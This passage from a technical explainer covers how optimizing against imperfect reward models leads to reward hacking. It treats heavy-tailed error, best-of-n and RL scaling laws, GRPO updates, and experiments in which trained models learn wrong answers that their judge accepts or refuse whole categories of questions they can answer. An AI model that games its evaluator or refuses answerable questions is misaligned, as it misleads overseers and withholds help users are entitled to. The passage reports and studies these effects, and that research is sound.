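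*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers error that is still independent of quality but need not be Gaussian. It examines how the average quality of outputs that score above a threshold t changes as t rises.

- If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.
- If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality returns to that of the original generator.

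Best-of-n has the same limits as n grows, because it is equivalent to selecting above a random threshold that tends to rise with n.

The tail of the error distribution affects how strongly a threshold favors better outputs. If the threshold is 10, an output of quality 0 needs an error of 10 to pass, and an output of quality 2 needs an error of 8. With standard normal errors, the better output is about 80 million times more likely to pass. With the 1/x³ tail, it is only about twice as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 100 it is only about 6% more likely. Passing then depends almost entirely on having a huge error, which good and bad outputs are about equally likely to have.

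El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the strength of Goodhart's law depends crucially on the tail of the error. They call the law weak if further optimization is useless and strong if it is harmful. However, independent error can never make selection worse on average than a random pick, since a better output always needs less error to reach the same score. The output of quality −5 could bring the average below zero only because its error depended on its quality.

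### Why a small KL divergence does not prevent this

A KL penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't rule this out. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original generator's scores have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while their KL divergence from that generator is arbitrarily close to zero.

Training can raise the average score by making a few extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more common. Raising the total probability of a set of rare outputs from q to a adds roughly a·ln(a/q) nats of KL divergence from the original distribution. Suppose the original chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. If training moves 1% of the probability to outputs that score above 1,000, the average score rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. Moving 0.01% to outputs that score above 100,000 raises the average by the same amount with a KL divergence of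 0.002 nats. The other outputs keep their original relative probabilities, so average quality barely changes unless the few promoted outputs are extraordinarily good. If the chance of scoring above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow, in which case quality could improve. When scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence does limit the average score.

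In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the reward distribution's tail. They raised the size of each reward-model score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a small Qwen model on the results with a KL penalty. This transformation preserves the ranking, so best-of-n would choose the same outputs, but it gives extreme scores far more influence in training. A stronger reward model's scores for the trained model's outputs rose at first and then collapsed.

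Best-of-n can't concentrate on rare outputs in the same way, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. When n is 1,000, an output with a one-in-a-billion probability has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being selected. Zhang and colleagues prove a corresponding limit on how fast the winner's score can grow. But the limit applies only to the score, and heavy-tailed error can still cancel the gain in quality.

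### What the tails of real evaluators look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic test, Starling's scores also looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would allow the low-KL strategy. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

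Later measurements on ordinary outputs mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a Skywork reward model's scores on competition mathematics. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely fitted a Gaussian tail. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report both light and heavy tails across 500 prompts, but they use "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Their result is therefore little evidence about the rare, enormous errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

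An evaluator's scores can have a light upper tail on ordinary text but a heavier one on outputs from a generator trained against it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find token sequences that a Skywork reward model overrated, even if they were nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. A light tail on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about the tail on outputs that reinforcement learning may find.

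Tail estimates are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of a toxicity classifier's scores. The index is positive when a tail is heavy and follows a power law. With 2,000 prompts, perturbing a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, also appeared heavy-tailed, but their tails looked light after Zhou converted them to log-odds. Whether best-of-n fails depends on how quality changes near the top of the ranking. The tail of the raw scores can't determine this by itself, because converting scores to log-odds can change the shape of the tail but never changes which candidate wins.

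Experiments have repeatedly found that quality eventually falls with more optimization. If errors were light-tailed, as light-tailed scores suggest, and also independent of quality, more optimization should keep helping. Kwa and colleagues think errors probably depend on quality, perhaps because outputs with very large errors have features that people dislike. They also allow that some reward models may have heavy tails that their tests missed. The unequal spreads that Yano and colleagues measured favor the first explanation, at least for problems with right and wrong answers.

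More selection can stop improving quality even when the evaluator's errors average zero at every level of quality, if the errors are not independent of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal and the evaluator is exact, except that outputs within one standard deviation of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre outputs. As selection increases, the winner's expected quality approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but quality stops growing in either case.

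### Evaluators that only accept or reject

Some evaluators give no graded score. A set of unit tests, for example, accepts or rejects a program, and the system can keep sampling until something passes. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, T the share of correct candidates that the evaluator accepts, and F its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A candidate is correct and accepted with probability pT, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. So the chance that an accepted candidate is correct is

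pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If attempts at a problem are independent, an accepted tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as an accepted first one. More attempts only make it more likely that the evaluator accepts one.

Suppose 20% of candidates are correct (p = 0.2), and the evaluator accepts 95% of correct answers (T = 0.95) and 65% of incorrect ones (F = 0.65). An accepted answer is then correct with probability 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or 27%, however long the search continues. Accepting every correct answer would raise this only to 28%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 5% would raise it to 83%. On a harder problem where only 2% of candidates are correct, an accepted answer would have only a 28% chance of being correct, even with a 5% false-positive rate. If an evaluator has no false positives, as with a proof checker, every answer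 it accepts is correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the evaluator and much larger test suites as the held-out check. Programs that passed the unit tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker generators. Some of these generators could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. The formula predicts part of this pattern, since a lower p means a larger share of errors among accepted answers even if F stays the same. So the result doesn't establish that a weaker model's mistakes are individually harder to detect.

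More attempts can still make results worse when a system faces many problems and wrong answers are harmful. For example, a system might face one easy problem with p = 0.8 and one hard problem with p = 0.02, and use an evaluator with T = 0.95 and F = 0.05. The system gives no answer if no attempt passes.

| Attempts per problem | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 3% | 58% |
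| Unlimited | 63% | 37% | 0% |

Extra attempts produce more correct answers, but most of the new answers are to the hard problem and are usually wrong. If a wrong answer subtracts as much value as a correct one adds, the average net value falls from 0.36 to 0.27. Stroebl and colleagues found the same trade-off on HumanEval. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. For some weak generators and large penalties, it was zero.

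Graded scores can avoid the fixed limit of pass/fail evaluation, because the highest score found can keep rising as the search grows. In Yano and colleagues' model, as the number of candidates n increases, accuracy on a problem approaches 100% if right answers dominate the highest scores, and zero if wrong answers do. With a perfect evaluator, the chance of failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single candidate is right. For p = 0.2 and n = 50, that is about 1 in 70,000. With an imperfect evaluator and Gaussian scores, the chance of failure falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of n, even when right answers dominate the highest scores.

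## How the gap grows with optimization pressure

Researchers put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale by plotting scores and true quality against d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. The Gaussian model predicts straight or nearly straight lines on this scale, so a clear bend in a measured curve points to something the model leaves out.

### The Gaussian prediction for reinforcement learning

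Training with a KL penalty of strength β, at its exact optimum, multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). Since the score U is the sum of quality V and error X, this factor equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Quality and error are independent, so exp(V/β) shifts only the distribution of quality and exp(X/β) shifts only the distribution of error.

1. The density of V is proportional to exp(−v²/(2σ_V²)). Multiplying it by exp(v/β) gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of σ_V²/β. Average true quality therefore rises by σ_V²/β.
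2. By the same calculation, the average error rises by σ_X²/β. The average score rises by the sum of the two, σ_U²/β.
3. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. For the scores, that is σ_U²/(2β²). The outputs have the same divergence as their scores, because the factor depends only on the score.
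4. Solving for β gives β = σ_U/√(2KL). The score gain is therefore σ_U·√(2KL), or about 1.41·σ_U·d.

Error makes up σ_X²/σ_U² = 1 − h² of this gain, the same share as in best-of-n, regardless of β. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1, each rises by 1 at a KL divergence of 1 nat. Halving β doubles both gains and raises the KL divergence to 4 nats.

Best-of-n comes close to this ideal. The table gives the average score gain in standard deviations of the score.

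| Candidates | KL (nats) | d | Best-of-n | Ideal reinforcement learning at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 4.28 | 4.47 |

No other method could exceed the values in the last column. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true quality is normally distributed, no policy with a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by more than σ_V·√(2K), however good the evaluator. In the Gaussian model, reinforcement learning with an imperfect evaluator achieves a fraction h of that maximum, the same fraction as in best-of-n.

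### The founding measurement

Measuring true quality at many levels of pressure would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by letting a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its score counted as true quality by definition. The experiment had three steps:

1. A generator wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs by giving the preference to the answer it scored higher. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for validation.
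2. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If R is the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

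- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error, but after settling on the one for best-of-n with data up to n = 1,000, they found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

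Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The gold score under best-of-n reaches its maximum at d = α/(2β), but a figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score itself.

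Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. It would fall to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. So if the formula holds, a best-of-n system can easily go past its peak but is unlikely to do worse than a single sample, unless its evaluator is so poor that the peak comes very early.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, so a developer who looked at a few prompts could easily miss the trend. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, with a gold score of 0.48. It picked an answer about a tornado from 100 candidates, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. It picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000 candidates, and that answer had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

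### What the bend measures

With independent Gaussian error, the gold score would have followed a line that was straight for reinforcement learning and almost straight for best-of-n. The proxy scores did rise roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that predicted them well. If the score rises by s·d, the overstatement under best-of-n is

s·d − d(α − βd) = (s − α)·d + β·d².

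The first term is the kind of overstatement that the Gaussian model predicts. The second term produces the bend and grows in proportion to the KL divergence itself, so error makes up a growing share of the score gain instead of staying fixed. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and s = 1.25, error makes up 20% of the gain at very low pressure, 60% at the peak and 100% at d = 4. A correction factor measured at n = 4 would therefore leave the winner's score too high at n = 1,000.

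The paper attributes the first term to regressional error and most of the second to extremal effects. The curve alone can't establish this, because the unequal spreads that Yano and colleagues measured would also bend it, even if every output resembled the proxy's training data.

### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were more robust. For both methods, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size, but under reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every proxy, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by making the decline later and gentler. Generator size mattered less, since a generator five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

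More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data barely reduced the validation loss, which was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

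Aouad and colleagues later found a clearer pattern in the effect of training data. They repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded each proxy's highest gold score at any n. This peak grew roughly as √(log M). The result held for all three proxy sizes, and also when they replaced best-of-n with the exact exponential reweighting that reinforcement learning aims for.

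Their theory explains why data helps so slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and contain no information about the quality of any others. Even perfect use of the data is therefore no better than picking the best of 2M known outputs, which limits the true gain to

σ_V·√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%. The two limits together suggest that the useful KL divergence grows like ln(pM), so each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as much data. The theory assumes that quality is normally distributed and that a comparison is informative only about the two outputs in it, whereas a neural network generalizes to others. The fit is good anyway, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but plain log M reaches 0.990 in the same test. The data favor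 √(log M) more clearly for the two larger proxies.

In the original experiments, the KL penalty made the generator stop at a smaller KL divergence. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, so it acted like stopping training early. This agrees with the Gaussian derivation, in which the penalty determines how far along the curve training goes but not the curve's shape. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. They ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty.

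Retraining the proxy could change the curve itself. The paper considers dividing training into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k and each with a proxy trained on fresh data. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Ten rounds would add 2.3·β·d to the gold score. This extra term involves only β, so fresh data would reduce the bend in the gold-score curve but not the ordinary overstatement. The paper didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

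All these results use a gold model in place of people. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a human. The experiments don't measure any difference between the gold score and what people want, which could cause a further decline.

### Why equal KL need not mean equal pressure

In these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it. The Gaussian calculation predicts the opposite, because ideal reinforcement learning raises the score slightly more per nat than best-of-n does.

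The difference arises because the KL divergence between two distributions of outputs has two parts:

KL of outputs = KL of scores + average KL among outputs with the same score.

Best-of-n changes how often each score occurs, but outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so it adds nothing to the second part of the KL divergence. PPO changes the weights of a neural network in many small steps, which can also alter wording, format or topic in ways that don't affect the score. If such changes add 8 nats and the change in scores adds 2, the measured divergence is 10 nats, but the pressure on the score is the same as in best-of-n at 2 nats. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in the PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

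The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy's score instead, so the proxy's score is a better common measure of pressure. However, it can't be used to compare different evaluators unless their scores have the same scale. The two methods still differed in that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy's score to produce the same gain in the gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

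Even with the same training method, a KL limit that is safe in one run may not be safe in another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia language model with a bonus for varied outputs instead of a penalty for drifting from the original generator. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models showed no immediate collapse at similar KL divergences.

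### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known, DPO (direct preference optimization), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the original generator. The logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one then acts as an implicit score. The training pairs cover only a tiny part of all possible outputs, so this score can be wrong elsewhere, just as a reward model's can.

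Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Their results show that overoptimization doesn't require repeated training on the same examples. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing.

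The formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a rise followed by a fall without determining the curve's exact shape. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, declined little or not at all when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of pushing them ever further apart. For models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit score on preference pairs had no visible relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have used it to tell that quality had peaked.

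### Measurements with newer models

Whether best-of-n accuracy declines within a realistic number of candidates depends strongly on the evaluator. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models, each selecting from 8,192 candidates generated by Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the generator's ordinary answers.

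| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the OASST reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell below its starting point as the number of candidates grew. The margin of error is about 1 point on GSM8K, so the loss is clear, but it is about 6 points on MMLU. The other reward models still gave a benefit at 8,192 candidates, though the benefit may have peaked at a smaller number. The largest reward model was not the best on two of the three tests.

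Huang and colleagues also bound the worst-case overstatement. If all we know about an evaluator is its root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs, the average error after selection is at most that error multiplied by the square root of the average squared reweighting factor. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at score quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average squared factor is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

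| Candidates | Worst-case overstatement | Overstatement for pure Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 3.8 |

Both columns are in units of the root-mean-square error. The worst case requires almost all of the error to fall on the few outputs with the highest scores. Real evaluators are probably nowhere near it, but an average error measured on ordinary outputs can't rule it out, and the guarantee from such a measurement gets much weaker as n grows.

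High benchmark rankings don't prevent a decline. The six reward models Yano and colleagues tested were among the top-ranked on RewardBench 2, and declines were especially common with one of them, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some specific turning points in robot control. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed n short sequences of movements at each decision, with n up to 75, and a physics simulator with deliberately added errors selected one. The same simulator without the errors determined the real outcome. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, the share of attempts completed safely fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. In a soda-handover task, it fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.

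Each of these cases is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers picked them for showing the effect and they rest on 50 and 10 attempts per setting. Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, safe completion rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. The error itself grew more clearly. When Khattar and colleagues let the simulator choose only among movements it predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, over the same set of decisions. The simulator's mistakes therefore influenced the choices more as n grew, even though the average outcome was still better than with no selection.

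In some cases, true quality doesn't improve even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward that favored surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of true quality stayed near zero. The Gaussian model predicts this result when the evaluator's reliability is zero, because the whole gain in score is then error.

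## Which evaluator errors a model learns in training

Best-of-n uses the evaluator to score a set of candidates once, whereas training uses it thousands of times and updates the generator after each batch. Some of the evaluator's errors cancel during training, while others build up.

### Fixed labels and accepted outputs

Suppose developers have a fixed set of answers labeled right or wrong, and a random 17% of the labels are mistaken. A model trained to predict the labels can still learn the correct pattern. Among 100 similar right answers, about 83 are labeled correctly, and the chance that most of the labels are wrong is less than one in a billion. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) cites earlier research on label noise, which found that neural networks can memorize random labels but learn patterns first.

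The same error rate does more harm when the learner writes the answers itself and trains only on those that the evaluator accepts. Say the learner is right 30% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27 | 3 |
| Wrong | 14 | 56 |

The evaluator misjudges 17 of the 100 answers, but the learner trains only on the 41 accepted answers, and 14 of those (34%) are wrong. The error rate is higher among accepted answers because most of the evaluator's correct verdicts were rejections, and this kind of training discards rejected answers.

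Filtering still helps in this example, raising the share of right answers from 30% to 66%. The effect of further rounds depends on whether the errors recur. *Fresh noise* is error that changes each time the evaluator scores an output. A *fixed error* recurs for the same output or the same kind of output. Suppose that after each round the learner produces answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones, and the evaluator then filters again.

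| Rounds of filtering | Right answers, fresh noise | Right answers, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 98% | 66% |

If the evaluator's noise is redrawn each round, a wrong answer that passed once has only a 20% chance of passing again, while a right answer has a 90% chance, so each round multiplies the odds that a surviving answer is right by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the errors are fixed, every answer that passed the first round passes all the later ones, so filtering again has no effect. Best-of-n selects only once, so both kinds of error harm it equally.

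Fresh noise can come from a model judge that samples its grades, or from software tests that sometimes time out. A reward model's errors are fixed, because it gives the same text the same score every time. But if an error depends on the exact wording of one long answer, and the generator never writes that answer again, training can't reward it twice, so the error does about as little lasting harm as fresh noise. The dangerous errors depend on something that recurs, such as a short answer, a style or a type of question.

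### One group-normalized update

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares outputs for the same prompt, shows how these errors enter the generator's weights. One update for one prompt has three steps:

1. The generator writes a group of G answers, and the evaluator gives them scores U₁ to U_G.
2. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage*, Aᵢ = (Uᵢ − Ū)/s, where Ū is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation.
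3. It adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Since each score is quality plus error, the advantage also has two parts:

Aᵢ = (Vᵢ − V̄)/s + (Xᵢ − X̄)/s.

An error that all the answers share cancels out of the second part. If all the answers are equally good, the first part is zero, so the whole update comes from error.

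Dividing by s also makes the update almost independent of how large the errors are. For example, four equally good answers with scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.01 get advantages of −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0, exactly the same as four answers with scores of 2, 6, 10 and 6. So an error of a hundredth of a point can change the generator as much as a real difference of several points. In practice, developers add a tiny constant to s, but it only matters when the scores are almost identical. As training makes a generator more consistent, more of its groups may have scores as close together as those in the first example.

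A single update of this kind does little damage, but the damage builds up if later updates push in the same direction. Suppose half of a generator's answers have a warm tone, which has no effect on their quality, and each update multiplies or divides the odds of a warm answer by 1.04. If a fixed error always favors warmth, the odds after 100 updates are about 50 to 1, and 98% of answers are warm. If the error is instead random and independent for each update, the changes mostly cancel, and the share of warm answers typically ends up between 40% and 60%. The shift in the log odds grows in proportion to the number of updates for a fixed error, but typically only in proportion to its square root for random noise.

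Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general formula for this. Let s now be the amount of some trait in an output, such as warmth, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average amount of the trait was E[s] and becomes E[ωs]. Because ω averages 1, the change is

E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A trait spreads if the outputs that have it gain probability, whether or not the trait causes the gain. Among equally good candidates, the gain depends only on evaluator error, so a trait spreads on average only if it is correlated with overrating. Noise drawn independently for each evaluation isn't correlated with any trait, so it doesn't make any trait spread on average.

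The formula also implies that a bad habit can spread even when the evaluator makes no errors. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included an answer suggested by someone else, and following the suggestion was correlated with being right. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The covariance computed from the models' probabilities closely tracked the growth of the habit.

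### Wrong verdicts on single answers

Yue and Vance tested which evaluator errors affect a generator's answers to questions it never saw in training. In 814 reinforcement-learning runs, the generator, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the evaluator accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the evaluator was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

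In each run, the researchers trained a generator using GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 others. The evaluators included an answer key, model judges of about the generators' size, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and artificial evaluators whose errors the researchers placed by hand. A judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold above which the answer was accepted.

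Generators learned to give wrong answers that their own evaluator accepted, but this mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, an evaluator accepted its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other evaluators did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

One of the artificial evaluators shows why. It accepted a wrong answer if a hash of the question and answer (an arbitrary but repeatable number computed from the text) fell within a certain range. This rule accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a generator could detect. After training, the generators got 83% to 85% of their wrong answers accepted on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance. They had memorized which wrong answers the evaluator accepted and learned nothing that applied to other questions.

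The memorizing came mainly from repeating questions. Yue and Vance varied how many times a run repeated the same question while keeping the number of steps fixed. The first repeat raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 12 points, and by the fourth repeat the total increase was 24 to 28 points. A hundred extra steps without more repeats added at most 3 points. A wrong verdict must recur before it has much effect, as the arithmetic for fixed errors suggests.

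Correct verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained generators with untrained ones that sampled 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" where the answers agreed least. On new questions, generators trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained ones on a 100-point scale. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher, which is within the margin of error. An evaluator's knowledge corrected only about one answer per hundred new questions.

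A lenient judge can still cause errors on new questions. At its default threshold, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that Llama barely learned to say "I don't know". Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with the answer key. On new questions, it applied the general lesson that answering is rewarded, but didn't repeat the specific wrong answers it had learned in training.

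### Doubts about a kind of question

Developers can make a lenient judge stricter by raising its threshold, but the judge can then reject correct answers. In one set of runs, Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained generator's answers. The Qwen judge then required a probability above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

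The judge was slightly less confident about capitals of states that no longer exist than about other capitals. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for such a capital, and the judge rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct answers to them. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other capitals of former states that it had answered correctly before training, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

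This is consistent with the rule that shared errors cancel, because the judge's doubt applied to every answer to the question but not to "I don't know", which always earned 0.5. Suppose seven of eight sampled replies are "Rome" and one is "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", the advantages are +0.38 for each "Rome" and −2.6 for "I don't know". If it rejects "Rome", every sign flips and the update favors refusing. The generator can use the question alone to determine when to refuse.

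To check that the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed record of its rejections and changed only those twelve verdicts. In the clearest case, the evaluator accepted the same number of answers overall as the answer key marked correct. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states when the evaluator accepted all twelve training answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve. In both cases, Llama said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of held-out questions.

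They also tried intermediate numbers, using a stricter evaluator that copied the Mistral judge. The table gives the share of known, unseen capitals of former states that each generator refused, averaged over two runs.

| Training answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four wrong verdicts among 750 questions were enough for Llama to give up most of a category.

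The generators also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected correct answers to different kinds of question. At the strict threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day states. Scoring the generator's answers with the judge would therefore not have shown exactly which questions the generator would refuse.

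Training had changed Llama's answers more than its knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

Across all their experiments, Yue and Vance compared an error's effect on new questions with its effect on training questions:

| Evaluator error | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
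| Rejects right answers to a random half of the questions of each type | 4% |
| Accepts the wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 9% |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
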